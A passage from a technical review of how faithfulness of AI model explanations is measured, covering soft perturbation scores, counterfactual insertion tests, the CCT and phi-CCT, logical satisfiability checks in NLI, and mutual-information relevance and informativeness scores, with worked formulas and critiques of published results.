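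These results show that a poor result for SHAP may be partly due to its neighbours. They concern the order of the features, so they don't show how much the necessity and sufficiency scores would change. The study also assumes that each feature can change independently of the others, which is rarely true of medical data. *Optimal Neighborhood Contexts in Explainable AI*, a follow-up by Pawar, O'Shea and colleagues, adds that the neighbourhood affects which questions an explanation can usefully answer.

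### Removing words in proportion to their importance

Another approach is to remove less of each word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero. In the sufficiency test, a token with an importance of 0.8 keeps each number with a probability of 0.8. In the comprehensiveness test, it loses each number with that probability. This is soft perturbation, and the scores are

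soft sufficiency = 1 − (drop with the important parts kept) / (drop with a blank input),

soft comprehensiveness = (drop with the important parts removed) / (drop with a blank input).

Each drop is the fall in the probability of the original prediction, counted as zero if the probability rises. Higher is better for both scores. They use the importance of every token, so nobody has to decide how many words to highlight.

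Zhao and Aletras tested how often each score rated a real explanation above random importance values, using five explanation methods and four datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better, though choosing at random would give 50%. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the shortfall, but these are still weak results for scores meant to identify faithful explanations.

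A later version for models that generate text keeps or blanks whole tokens instead of parts of their vectors. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that when each token's importance is also its probability of being kept, methods that assign higher importance to every token keep more of the text. This raises their sufficiency scores even if they don't identify which words matter.

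Huang and Chan correct this by raising every importance value s to a power α, chosen so that the average of s^α equals a target π. Suppose one method gives three sentences the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those values, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.5 sentences on average and the second keeps 1.07, although both rank the sentences in the same order. With π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, and both end up with the same values. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws per target, and report the area under the resulting curve.

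These are the soft sufficiency scores for film reviews with Llama, an open language model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own explanation method.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random values | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
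| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The two scores have different scales, so only their rankings can be compared. Random values fall from second place to last, and Value Zeroing rises from last to second.

The correction works less well for comprehensiveness. On the same reviews, random values still beat five of the eight explanation methods tested. With Mistral, another open model, they beat all eight on SST-2. Either the methods are poor at finding what the model needs, or blanking tokens disturbs the model in ways that have little to do with its reasons for a prediction. The correction makes each method remove the same amount of text, but it does not make the altered input less unusual, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. Blanking also replaces a token with a vector of zeros, one of the replacements that did badly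 in the 2021 comparison.

Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, are especially hard to interpret. With Llama, comprehensiveness scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. The scores may be this high because the model often gives a blank input the same answer as the real passage, which makes the divisor small. These large values also dominate the averages. Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness over five datasets but ranks fourth without BoolQ.

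### What a published score has to state

A necessity score of 0.40 means little unless readers know exactly what replaced the cited reasons. "We removed the words" could mean deleting them or replacing them with mask tokens or zeros. If a language model wrote the replacements, readers also need to know which model and what text it was trained on, and preferably see some examples of its output.

The description should also specify the reference distribution, including whether the replacements had to fit the rest of the input and whether the sampled cases had the same prediction as the original. If the explained model was trained with masked inputs, the description should include that too.

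The number of runs determines how much of a score could be chance. For a share p estimated from n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.40, it is 0.13 with 15 runs and 0.05 with 100. With 15 runs per text, an average over thousands of texts can be precise, but the score for one explanation can't. Extra runs don't correct a badly chosen replacement. For example, deleting a fixed sentence from a deterministic model's input needs only one run, but the result can still be misleading.

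For the loan applicant, a complete statement would read, "We ran the lender's model 100 times, each time replacing the income with a value drawn uniformly from 20,000 to 120,000 and leaving the savings unchanged. The model refused the application in 40 of those runs, so income had a necessity of 0.40 (standard error 0.05)."

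## Do language models cite the factors that decided their answers?

A free-text explanation isn't part of the input, so researchers can't test it by deleting it. They first have to link it to something in the input that they can change. One way is to make the model choose its reasons from a fixed list of input features. Another is to insert a word into the input and check whether the new explanation mentions it. Researchers can also work out what else the model should accept if its explanation is right, and test whether it does.

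### Choosing reasons from a list

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave language models two tasks in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. In the first, the model matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors. Each client had 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals. In the second, the model rated the risk of each of 100 invented requests to a chatbot from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each request combined an ordinary question with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity, requests for illegal advice and jailbreak attempts, which try to get around a model's safety rules. In both tasks, the model also had to name the three features that had most influenced its answer, in order of importance.

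The models had to choose feature names from a fixed list. When they instead named features in their own words, repeating the same query changed the wording in 93% of the positions for clients and 86% for requests. With fixed names, both figures fell to about 24%, partly because paraphrases no longer counted as changes.

To measure a feature's necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed that feature alone and counted how often the answer changed over three runs. For clients, they tried to use the most different value allowed, for example changing the lowest income bracket to the highest. For requests, they deleted the risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they kept the feature, marked the client's other 17 features as unknown or deleted the request's other risky passages, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They instructed the models to consider, when ranking features, both whether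 the outcome would change if the feature were different and whether the feature alone would determine it.

The study reports results for eight models, but four of them are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the averages:

| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
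| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Averaging GPT-5.4's four results and counting them as one would lower the advisor correlation with sufficiency to 0.304 and change the other correlations by less than 0.02.

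The correlations are Spearman correlations over three features. If no two features have the same score, the formula is 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between a feature's place in the model's list and its place by measured score. Swapping two neighbours in a correctly ordered list gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and reversing the list gives −1. The average of 0.349 is lower than the 0.5 we would get if every list had two neighbours swapped, but higher than the zero expected from a random order. The average leaves out responses in which all three features had the same score.

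The averages combine very different results from individual models. On prompt risk, Haiku 4.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.014 with necessity, against 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model can also rank its reasons well and still omit stronger ones. On advisor choice, Sonnet 5's ranking agreed with necessity much better than Opus 4.6's (0.571 against 0.181), but Sonnet 5 left out a stronger feature more often (64% of responses against 51%).

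### How bad are the omissions?

The comparison with uncited features is demanding because it tests whether any of a client's 15 uncited features scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three cited ones. If every feature had a different score, three features chosen at random would be the top three only once in 816 attempts. The models did far better than that, although ties helped them, since an uncited feature counted against them only if its score was strictly higher.

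The models look better when whole sets of features are compared. On advisor choice, the three cited features had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three best uncited features. Average sufficiency was 0.264 against 0.261. With two features in each set, the cited features had higher necessity (0.640 against 0.617) but lower sufficiency (0.323 against 0.345).

The models therefore cited features about as strong as the strongest ones they left out, which is respectable but falls short of finding the top three. These results are also averages of scores for single features. Pawar and colleagues never changed or kept all three cited features together, so the study doesn't show whether the explanation as a whole was necessary or sufficient. This matters when several features support the same answer.

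The low omission rates on prompt risk make the models' citations look more complete than they are. When a request contains only three risky passages, a model that cites all three has nothing left to omit. Ties probably lower the rates too. The best uncited feature had an average sufficiency of only 0.112, and the third cited feature averaged 0.042, so in many comparisons both must have scored zero.

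The models also tended to cite the most alarming category. They cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the risk score. Someone who used the explanations to decide which risks to watch for would overestimate how much jailbreak attempts affected the score.

### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5.4 left out fewer strong features when it reasoned for longer:

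| Reasoning effort | Stronger feature omitted, advisor choice | Stronger feature omitted, prompt risk | Correlation with necessity, advisor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

"Stronger" here refers to sufficiency. Omissions fell at every step, but the ranking stopped improving after medium effort. The results come from one model and 100 cases per job. Reasoning may also change how the model makes its decision, so the explanations could have improved because the decisions became easier to explain.

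### What the replacements show

As in the last section, the size of a necessity score depends on what replaces the feature's original value. For two of the Claude models on advisor choice, the three cited features had average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 when replaced with contrasting values, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 when marked as unknown. The order stayed the same, which supports using these scores for rankings.

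Pawar and colleagues got a more worrying result from a third replacement, in which they swapped a risky passage for another from the same category, such as one piece of profanity for another. The risk score still changed about 31% of the time, with almost no difference between the first, second and third cited categories. When they replaced a passage from the first cited category with one from a contrasting category, the score changed 71% of the time. Some change within a category is reasonable because two passages can differ in severity, but the result suggests that a model's risk score depends partly on details that a category name can't convey.

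The contrasting values also change some ratings much more than others. On a scale from 1 to 10, a value x becomes 11 − x, so a client's rating of 1 for retirement planning becomes 10, but a rating of 5 becomes only 6. A feature with a middling value could get a low necessity score just because the test hardly changed it.

Any change in the risk score counts equally, so a fall from 5 to 4 is as much evidence of necessity as a fall from 5 to 1. This makes necessity easier to show and sufficiency harder. The clients and requests are synthetic, and Pawar and colleagues can't release them, so nobody else can repeat the exact test. The results also apply only to choosing from a fixed list of names. A model explaining itself freely might give a reason that isn't on the list.

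### Inserting a word and looking for it

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates explanations that models write in free text. Its Counterfactual Test inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the prediction changes, the insertion made a difference, so the explanation of the new prediction should mention it. The test counts an explanation that omits the insertion as unfaithful.

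In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts that the second neither follows from nor contradicts the first. When the researchers add "blue" before "suit", the model predicts a contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

The researchers found insertions in two ways. They put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they trained a second model to suggest insertions that would lead to a different label. Each method tried four positions in each text, with four candidates per position. The explained models were versions of T5-base, a small language model, trained on human explanations in four different ways. These are the worst results for each dataset, using both kinds of insertion:

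| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction | Share of those with an unfaithful explanation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column covers only explanations of altered inputs, so it isn't the share of explanations that are unfaithful in normal use. Trying more insertions would probably raise the figures, since a model can pass because the search didn't find the right word to insert.

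Another difficulty is that an inserted word can change the prediction indirectly. "Blue" might shift the model's attention to another part of the sentence, which might then decide the answer. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but expect it to be rare, and they think an explanation should mention the insertion anyway. They also checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanations that paraphrased the inserted word.

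*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, with 20 insertions per input that a GPT model writes to fit the context. But *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether such tests measure faithfulness or only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's own outputs. The objection applies equally to the fixed-list test. Both tests can show that an explanation disagrees with the model's behaviour, but neither examines the computation inside the model.

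### The loophole and its repair

A model can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the inserted word will always be there. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this loophole and argue that a useful explanation should also leave out words that made no difference.

They also object to counting only label changes, because an insertion that raises a label's probability from 1% to 49% may leave the prediction unchanged, while a much smaller increase, from 49% to 51%, may change it.

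Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) uses every insertion, including those that leave the prediction unchanged. It measures the impact I of an insertion by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities:

I = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|.

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of label k before and after the insertion. M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two:

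CCT = Σ(I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √(Σ(I − Ī)² × Σ(M − M̄)²).

The bars mark averages. The score is 1 at best and 0 if mentions have no linear relationship with impact.

The earlier film review has a probability of 0.92 for "positive", and the results for the four insertions here are invented. With only two labels, the impact of an insertion is the change in the probability of "positive".

| Insertion | Probability of "positive" | Impact | Mentioned? |
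|---|---|---|---|
| I would *never* watch it again | 0.32 | 0.60 | Yes (1) |
| I would *reluctantly* watch it again | 0.52 | 0.40 | No (0) |
| The *tedious* plot drags | 0.72 | 0.20 | Yes (1) |
| The *central* plot drags | 0.92 | 0.00 | No (0) |

The average impact is 0.30 and the average of M is 0.5. The top of the fraction is

(0.30 × 0.5) + (0.10 × −0.5) + (−0.10 × 0.5) + (−0.30 × −0.5) = 0.20.

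The squared deviations add up to 0.20 for impact and 1 for mentions, so the CCT is 0.20/√0.20 = 0.447.

These explanations would pass the Counterfactual Test because only "never" changes the label, and the explanation mentions it. The CCT is well below 1 because the explanations leave out "reluctantly", which had twice the impact of "tedious". If the explanations had copied the whole review, M would be 1 in every row. The numerator and denominator would then both be zero, and the CCT would be undefined.

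Siegel and colleagues compared the two tests on the Llama 2 language models. These are the results for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained its answer after giving it:

| Dataset | Counterfactual Test: unfaithful | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the first test and the worst on the second. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. The model probably copied this style from the 20 human-written examples in its prompt, so the scores depend on the examples as well as the model.

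### Model size and long explanations

Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the label probabilities that the CCT needs. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore propose the phi-CCT in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. It sets the impact I to 1 if the predicted label changes and to 0 otherwise. In the film example, only the first insertion has an impact of 1, and the correlation becomes 0.5/√0.75 = 0.577. Across the study's models, datasets and prompts, the phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variation in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original Counterfactual Test.

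The study covers 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and uses 20,000 insertions per dataset. Scores rose with task accuracy and, within each family, with model size.

Two of its examples, both from the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, suggest why accuracy might help. In the first example, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour, and the second sentence says she wants them to enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changes the prediction from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation mentions the word. In the other example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. Describing the building as "greyish" raises the model's probability that the man is outdoors from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation is only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

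"Exultantly" is a sensible reason for the new answer, so a model that simply justified the answer would probably mention it, but only a model that reported its own behaviour would have cause to mention "greyish". More accurate models probably change their answers for sensible reasons more often, so their higher scores could come partly from better decisions rather than better reporting. Siegel and colleagues make the related point that on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's plausible explanation is likely to be faithful too. The results may not carry over to cases where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

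The study also found that correlation can favour short explanations. Suppose a model mentions 50% of the insertions that change its answer and 5% of the others when it explains itself briefly. At greater length, it mentions 90% and 30%. If a is the first percentage, b is the second, and k is the number of insertions that change the answer divided by the number that don't, then

phi-CCT = √k (a − b) / √((ak + b)((1 − a)k + 1 − b)).

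If half of all insertions change the answer, k is 1, and the long explanations score higher, at 0.61 to 0.50. If only 2% do, k is 2/98, and the short ones score higher, at 0.27 to 0.18, even though the explanations are the same. When few insertions matter, most of the inserted words that a long explanation mentions had no effect on the answer, which lowers the correlation. Few insertions matter in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% changed Qwen's answer.

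To remove this effect, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths and plot a against b for each length. They then join the points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the resulting outline is the F-AUROC score, which is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to impact and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. The invented model scores 0.85, however rare the important insertions are. F-AUROC was more strongly related to accuracy than any other score in the study.

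All of these scores are based on matching the inserted word or another form of it, so they miss synonyms. They also give credit for a mention such as "the word 'never' is irrelevant here", and they don't measure whether the rest of the explanation makes sense. The insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so the tests don't cover other kinds of reasons. If the input already contains a sufficient reason, the tests can also miss a second one.

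### Testing what an explanation implies

A stricter test would use the meaning of the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues tried this by turning explanations into new inputs. One of their models predicted that two sentences neither implied nor contradicted each other, and generated the explanation that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat." When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, the model predicted that the second followed from the first, so its explanation didn't lead to its original answer.

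On e-SNLI, the researchers could build such pairs for only 39% to 45% of the inputs, because the explanation had to fit a known template and supply two complete sentences. Of the explanations they could test, 17% to 24% failed. On ComVE, they could test every explanation, and 23% to 40% failed.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, use logic to work out what the model should predict next. NLI, or natural language inference, is the sentence-pair task in e-SNLI, where a hypothesis can follow from a premise (entailment), contradict it or do neither (neutral). Their method finds the two things that the explanation relates, A and B, and rewrites the hypothesis:

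| Original label | Explanation | Rewritten hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A dog (A) is an animal (B) | "The dog is barking" becomes "The animal is barking" | Entailment |
| Contradiction | Nobody can be angry (A) and happy (B) at once | "An angry man grills vegetables" becomes "A happy man grills vegetables" | Entailment |
| Neutral | Looking on (A) does not mean waiting for a turn (B) | "The skateboarders are looking" | Entailment |
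| Neutral | The same | "The skateboarders are waiting for their turn" | Neutral |

If the explained model is consistent with its own reason, it should predict the expected label. The score is 1 − d, where d is the distance between the expected label and the model's prediction. In the simplest version, d is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. Other versions compare probabilities. Copying the input wouldn't help a model, because the test requires a relation between A and B.

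Sia and colleagues tested a classifier that compares pictures with sentences, so each premise was a picture. A language model did the rewriting after seeing 20 handwritten examples for each label. To check that bad explanations lower the score, they gave the explanation generator only part of its usual information. In a version of the score with no lower limit, the average was 0.126 with full information, −0.055 with only the picture, −0.200 with only the hypothesis and −0.245 with only the label.

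They also had people label rewritten hypotheses and checked whether the score was higher when the classifier's label matched the human one. Their measure is 0.5 when the score can't separate matches from mismatches and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The same version reached 0.74 for contradictions, 0.75 for entailments and between 0.63 and 0.64 for neutral cases.

Those figures exclude every case in which people disagreed with the label the logic predicted. These made up 46.6% of cases for contradictions and 13.3% for entailments. Including them lowered the figure for contradictions from 0.74 to 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

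Sia and colleagues blame poor explanations in the dataset. Some certainly are poor, such as one that says "Two men shooting each other" contradicts a picture because dogs and men are different species. The rewritten hypothesis has two dogs shooting each other. But the rule for contradictions also works only if the explanation gives every reason for the conflict. Another hypothesis says that a dog is sitting on a porch, and its explanation is that a dog can't run and sit at the same time. If the picture showed a dog running on a beach, the rewritten hypothesis, "A dog is running on a porch", would still contradict it. The test would then fail an explanation that correctly gave one of the classifier's two reasons.

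## What do relevance and informativeness scores measure?

The tests in the last section had to link each explanation to something in the input that researchers could change. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) proposes two scores that can be computed without such a link and without rerunning the explained model. The paper treats the explanation E as a message. The relevance score estimates I(X; E), the amount of information the message carries about the input X. The informativeness score estimates I(Y; E), the amount it carries about the label Y.

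The main argument for these scores is that they put different kinds of explanation on one scale. Researchers usually test highlights by masking words, but they test free text with a proxy model, a second model that predicts the output from the explanation, so the results can't be compared. Relevance and informativeness scores are based on mutual information, which is measured in nats for both kinds of explanation.

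High relevance is supposed to be good because an explanation that depends closely on the input should contain fewer invented details. Dembinsky and colleagues, however, consider lower values of the same quantity better, since a simple explanation leaves out most of the input. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), which explains recommendations, defines "informativeness" differently, as how much better an explanation fits the past choices that a counterfactual method singled out than it fits the rest of the user's history.

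### Estimating relevance by matching

Nobody can list the probability of every possible review and explanation, so Zhu and Rudzicz estimate relevance with InfoNCE, a method that trains a scorer to match explanations with inputs.

An embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers. The scorer then takes a batch of N input–explanation pairs and gives every combination of an input x and an explanation e a positive score,

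g(x, e) = exp(xᵀWe),

where W is a table of weights learned from training pairs. Dividing the score for an explanation's true input by the total for all N inputs gives q, the probability of a correct match. The estimate is

relevance = ln N + average of ln q.

Suppose a batch contains four film reviews, and one has the explanation "the reviewer praises the acting". If only that review praises the acting, a good scorer can give it a probability close to 1, and the explanation scores about ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If two of the four do, a good scorer gives each of them 0.5, and the score falls to 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693. A scorer that guesses gives each review 0.25, for a score of zero. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), the ideal scorer learns how much more likely an explanation is with a given input than in general.

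The InfoNCE estimate can't exceed ln N, where N is the batch size, because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit is 3.47 nats for a batch of 32 and 4.16 for a batch of 64. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) found that when the true information is large and the batch is small, InfoNCE gives stable estimates that are much too low. According to *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), keeping this underestimate small requires a batch of at least e^I, where I is the true information in nats. Measuring 10 nats would therefore take a batch of at least about 22,000.

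### Estimating informativeness by prediction

There are only a few possible labels, so a simpler method works for informativeness. Zhu and Rudzicz train one predictor that sees the explanation and another that sees a null input with no information about the label. The score is the difference in how well the two predict:

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E).

V is the family of permitted predictors. H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −ln p(true label) that any predictor in V can reach from the null input, and H_V(Y | E) is the lowest that any can reach from the explanation E. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E), is called V-information.

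*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen set of predictors can use. The paper motivates this with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to someone who can't break the code. When there are no limits on the predictors, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

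The limits matter here because Zhu and Rudzicz's predictors are linear, so they only add up weighted numbers. For example, suppose four equally common explanations say that the acting is superb, not superb, dreadful, or not dreadful. The first and last go with a positive label and the others with a negative one, so the explanation determines the label and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If each explanation is represented by two numbers, one for whether the adjective is favourable and one for whether "not" is present, neither number alone helps predict the label, and no weighted sum of them gets all four labels right. The best linear predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5 every time, so the V-information is zero.

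If an embedding instead had one number for overall praise, the same predictor could extract all 0.693 nats. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such an embedding makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that information stored in a highly nonlinear form can be fully present but almost unusable. A low informativeness score may therefore reflect the embedding or the predictor rather than the explanation.

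### The experiment

Zhu and Rudzicz drew 12,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and used 8,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing. The highlights were words that people had marked. For the free text, they gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) the two sentences, the correct label and the word "because", and had it finish the sentence. They repeated everything with embeddings from RoBERTa, OpenAI and the company Cohere.

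These are the average scores in nats for two of the embeddings:

| Embedding | Explanation | Relevance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highlights | 3.41 | 0.00291 |
| OpenAI | Free text | 2.88 | −0.00179 |
| RoBERTa | Highlights | 0.0609 | 0.0105 |
| RoBERTa | Free text | 0.000 | 0.0321 |

Cohere's relevance scores were close to OpenAI's, at 3.33 for highlights and about 2.7 for free text (calculated from the average of 2.06 over all six settings). Informativeness reached 0.208 with Cohere.

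To find out what the scores measure, Zhu and Rudzicz compared them with other properties of the same explanations. Some were simple measures of overlap with the input, such as shared words, editing distance and the similarity of the two embeddings. The rest came from a language model, text-davinci-003, which rated its agreement with nine statements about each explanation, for example that it was convincing or easy for a student to understand. Four of the nine concerned the quality of the reasoning. The table gives the share of the variation in each score that these properties account for:

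| Explanation and embedding | Relevance, from overlap | Informativeness, from reasoning ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, Cohere | 60% | 3.9% |
| Free text, OpenAI | 57% | 16% |
| Free text, RoBERTa | 2.5% | 21% |
| Highlights, Cohere | 33% | 4.2% |
| Highlights, OpenAI | 18% | 18% |
| Highlights, RoBERTa | 1.9% | 19% |

Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that relevance is mostly about overlap in words and meaning, and that informativeness covers more than reasoning.

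The first conclusion follows partly from how the score is computed. The scorer multiplies the two embeddings together, and one of the overlap measures is the similarity of those same embeddings, so some agreement was inevitable. The second conclusion is too favorable, because accounting for 16% of the variation doesn't count in the score's favor if better-rated explanations tend to score lower. With highlights, informativeness was negatively correlated with the ratings for reasoning and relevance. With free text, its correlation with ratings such as coherence and clarity was positive for RoBERTa, absent for Cohere and negative for OpenAI.

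### How close are the relevance scores to the ceiling?

The batch size was 64 in five of the six settings and 32 for free text with RoBERTa, so the ceiling was ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, in all the settings with high scores. The OpenAI averages are 82% of the ceiling for highlights and 69% for free text. Several of the paper's examples score 4.1589, which equals the ceiling to four decimal places.

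The score is at its maximum for those examples. An explanation that fits one input in 64 gets the same score as one that fits one input in 2,000, although the second carries up to 7.6 nats of information. The maximum also shrinks the measured difference between highlights and free text, because more of the best matches are capped at the same value.

It also explains why the scores are so small, which surprised Zhu and Rudzicz. Relevance could never have exceeded 4.16, and informativeness is limited because the label has only ln 3 = 1.10 nats of uncertainty when three labels are equally common, as they roughly are in e-SNLI. Zhu and Rudzicz instead compare the scores with the 1,024 × ln 2 = 710 nats (the paper says 618) that two lists of 1,024 binary numbers could share, and suggest that the numbers in an embedding may be highly correlated.

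InfoNCE's accuracy below the ceiling is also in doubt. Zhu and Rudzicz tested six estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 nats. InfoNCE had an average squared error of 41.08, only slightly lower than the error from estimating zero every time, which would be (4 + 16 + 36 + 64 + 100)/5 = 44. They chose InfoNCE because its results varied least, which was sensible given the alternatives. On the e-SNLI explanations, InfoNCE averaged 2.06 nats, while two of the other estimators gave more than 100, one gave −197 and one gave 1.42 million.

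### What the scores reward

The easiest way to get a high relevance score is to copy the input, since nothing is easier to match with a text than the text itself. Four of the paper's examples, scored with the Cohere embeddings, show this and a matching problem with informativeness:

| Sentence pair and label | Explanation | Relevance | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sleeps on a bench; he has his eyes open (contradiction) | Sleeping usually requires closed eyes | 3.29 | 3.18 |
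| A woman rests by a large body of water; she is in a desert (contradiction) | A highlight of nearly all the words | 4.16 | 1.78 |
| A biker rides around a curve; the person is on a bike (entailment) | Someone is riding a bicycle around a curve | 4.15 | Close to 0 |
| A man is bowling; he is a professional bowler (neutral) | The text gives no opinion about the man or the activity | 0.01 | 1.70 |

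The first explanation is the best of the four but has only the third-highest relevance. The third explanation repeats the input and comes within 0.02 nats of the ceiling.

Relevance does catch the last explanation, which has little to do with bowling, but informativeness doesn't. ChatGPT tends to explain neutral pairs by saying that the text "does not indicate" or "does not specify" something. A predictor can learn that such phrases go with the neutral label whether or not the rest of the sentence makes sense. (REV, which the next section covers, uses conditional V-information to subtract what a restated answer already gives away.)

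A highlight can also be informative for the wrong reason. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes high mutual information with the label as the most widely used criterion for selecting highlights. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Explanation?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues) points out that features can meet this criterion just because they happen to occur with the label in the data, as comments on taste do in the beer reviews described earlier.

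### Why is informativeness so close to zero?

With the OpenAI embeddings, the score was slightly below zero, even though ChatGPT had the correct label when it wrote each explanation and we would expect its sentences to reveal a good deal about that label.

A single explanation can have a negative score, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that V-information itself can't be negative, because the best predictor could always ignore a misleading explanation. An average of −0.00179 therefore contains some error from training or sampling.

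In some settings, the predictors were probably much worse than the best possible ones. With three equally common labels, the best predictor without an explanation gives each label a probability of 1/3, so no explanation could score above 1.10 nats. But the explanation about sleeping scored 3.18, and a highlight of "man woman" scored 3.56. To produce these scores, the predictor with the null input must have given the true label a probability of at most 0.042 and 0.028, respectively. One possible cause is that the null input was a list of random numbers, which can affect a predictor's output even though they carry no information. A weak null predictor makes explanations look more informative than they are, so even the 0.208 for Cohere may be too high.

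Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that RoBERTa's embeddings keep the labels in regions that are easy to separate linearly. They base this on a plot of relevance against informativeness, where RoBERTa's free-text explanations form clear clusters by label. If the embeddings separated the labels that well, a linear predictor should have scored close to 1.10 nats, but it scored 0.0321. The clusters could instead come from predictors that gave nearly the same probabilities whatever the explanation, because all explanations with the same label would then get nearly the same score.

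### Changing the embedding

The explanations were the same under all three embeddings, but the relevance score for highlights fell from 3.41 with OpenAI to 0.0609 with RoBERTa. The lower score means the scorer was hardly better than chance at matching explanations with inputs, which a person could do easily for most of these pairs.

When embeddings give different relevance scores, it is reasonable to treat the highest as the best guide to what the texts contain. An embedding can lose information about a text but can't add any, and InfoNCE is designed to give a lower bound. RoBERTa's near-zero scores therefore reflect a failure to measure the information in the texts.

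That argument doesn't work for informativeness, because V-information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, as Zhu and Rudzicz note. Highlights score higher than free text with OpenAI embeddings but lower with RoBERTa. The paper also describes free text as most informative with the OpenAI embeddings, but its table gives them a lower score than RoBERTa.

Newer methods use a language model in place of embeddings. *PromptNCE* (2026) prompts a model for the probabilities needed to calculate how informative two texts are about each other, and checks the results against values derived from human data. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a model to judge whether two texts come from the same source. These methods don't require choosing an embedding, but their scores depend on the language model used.

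### Is there a trade-off?

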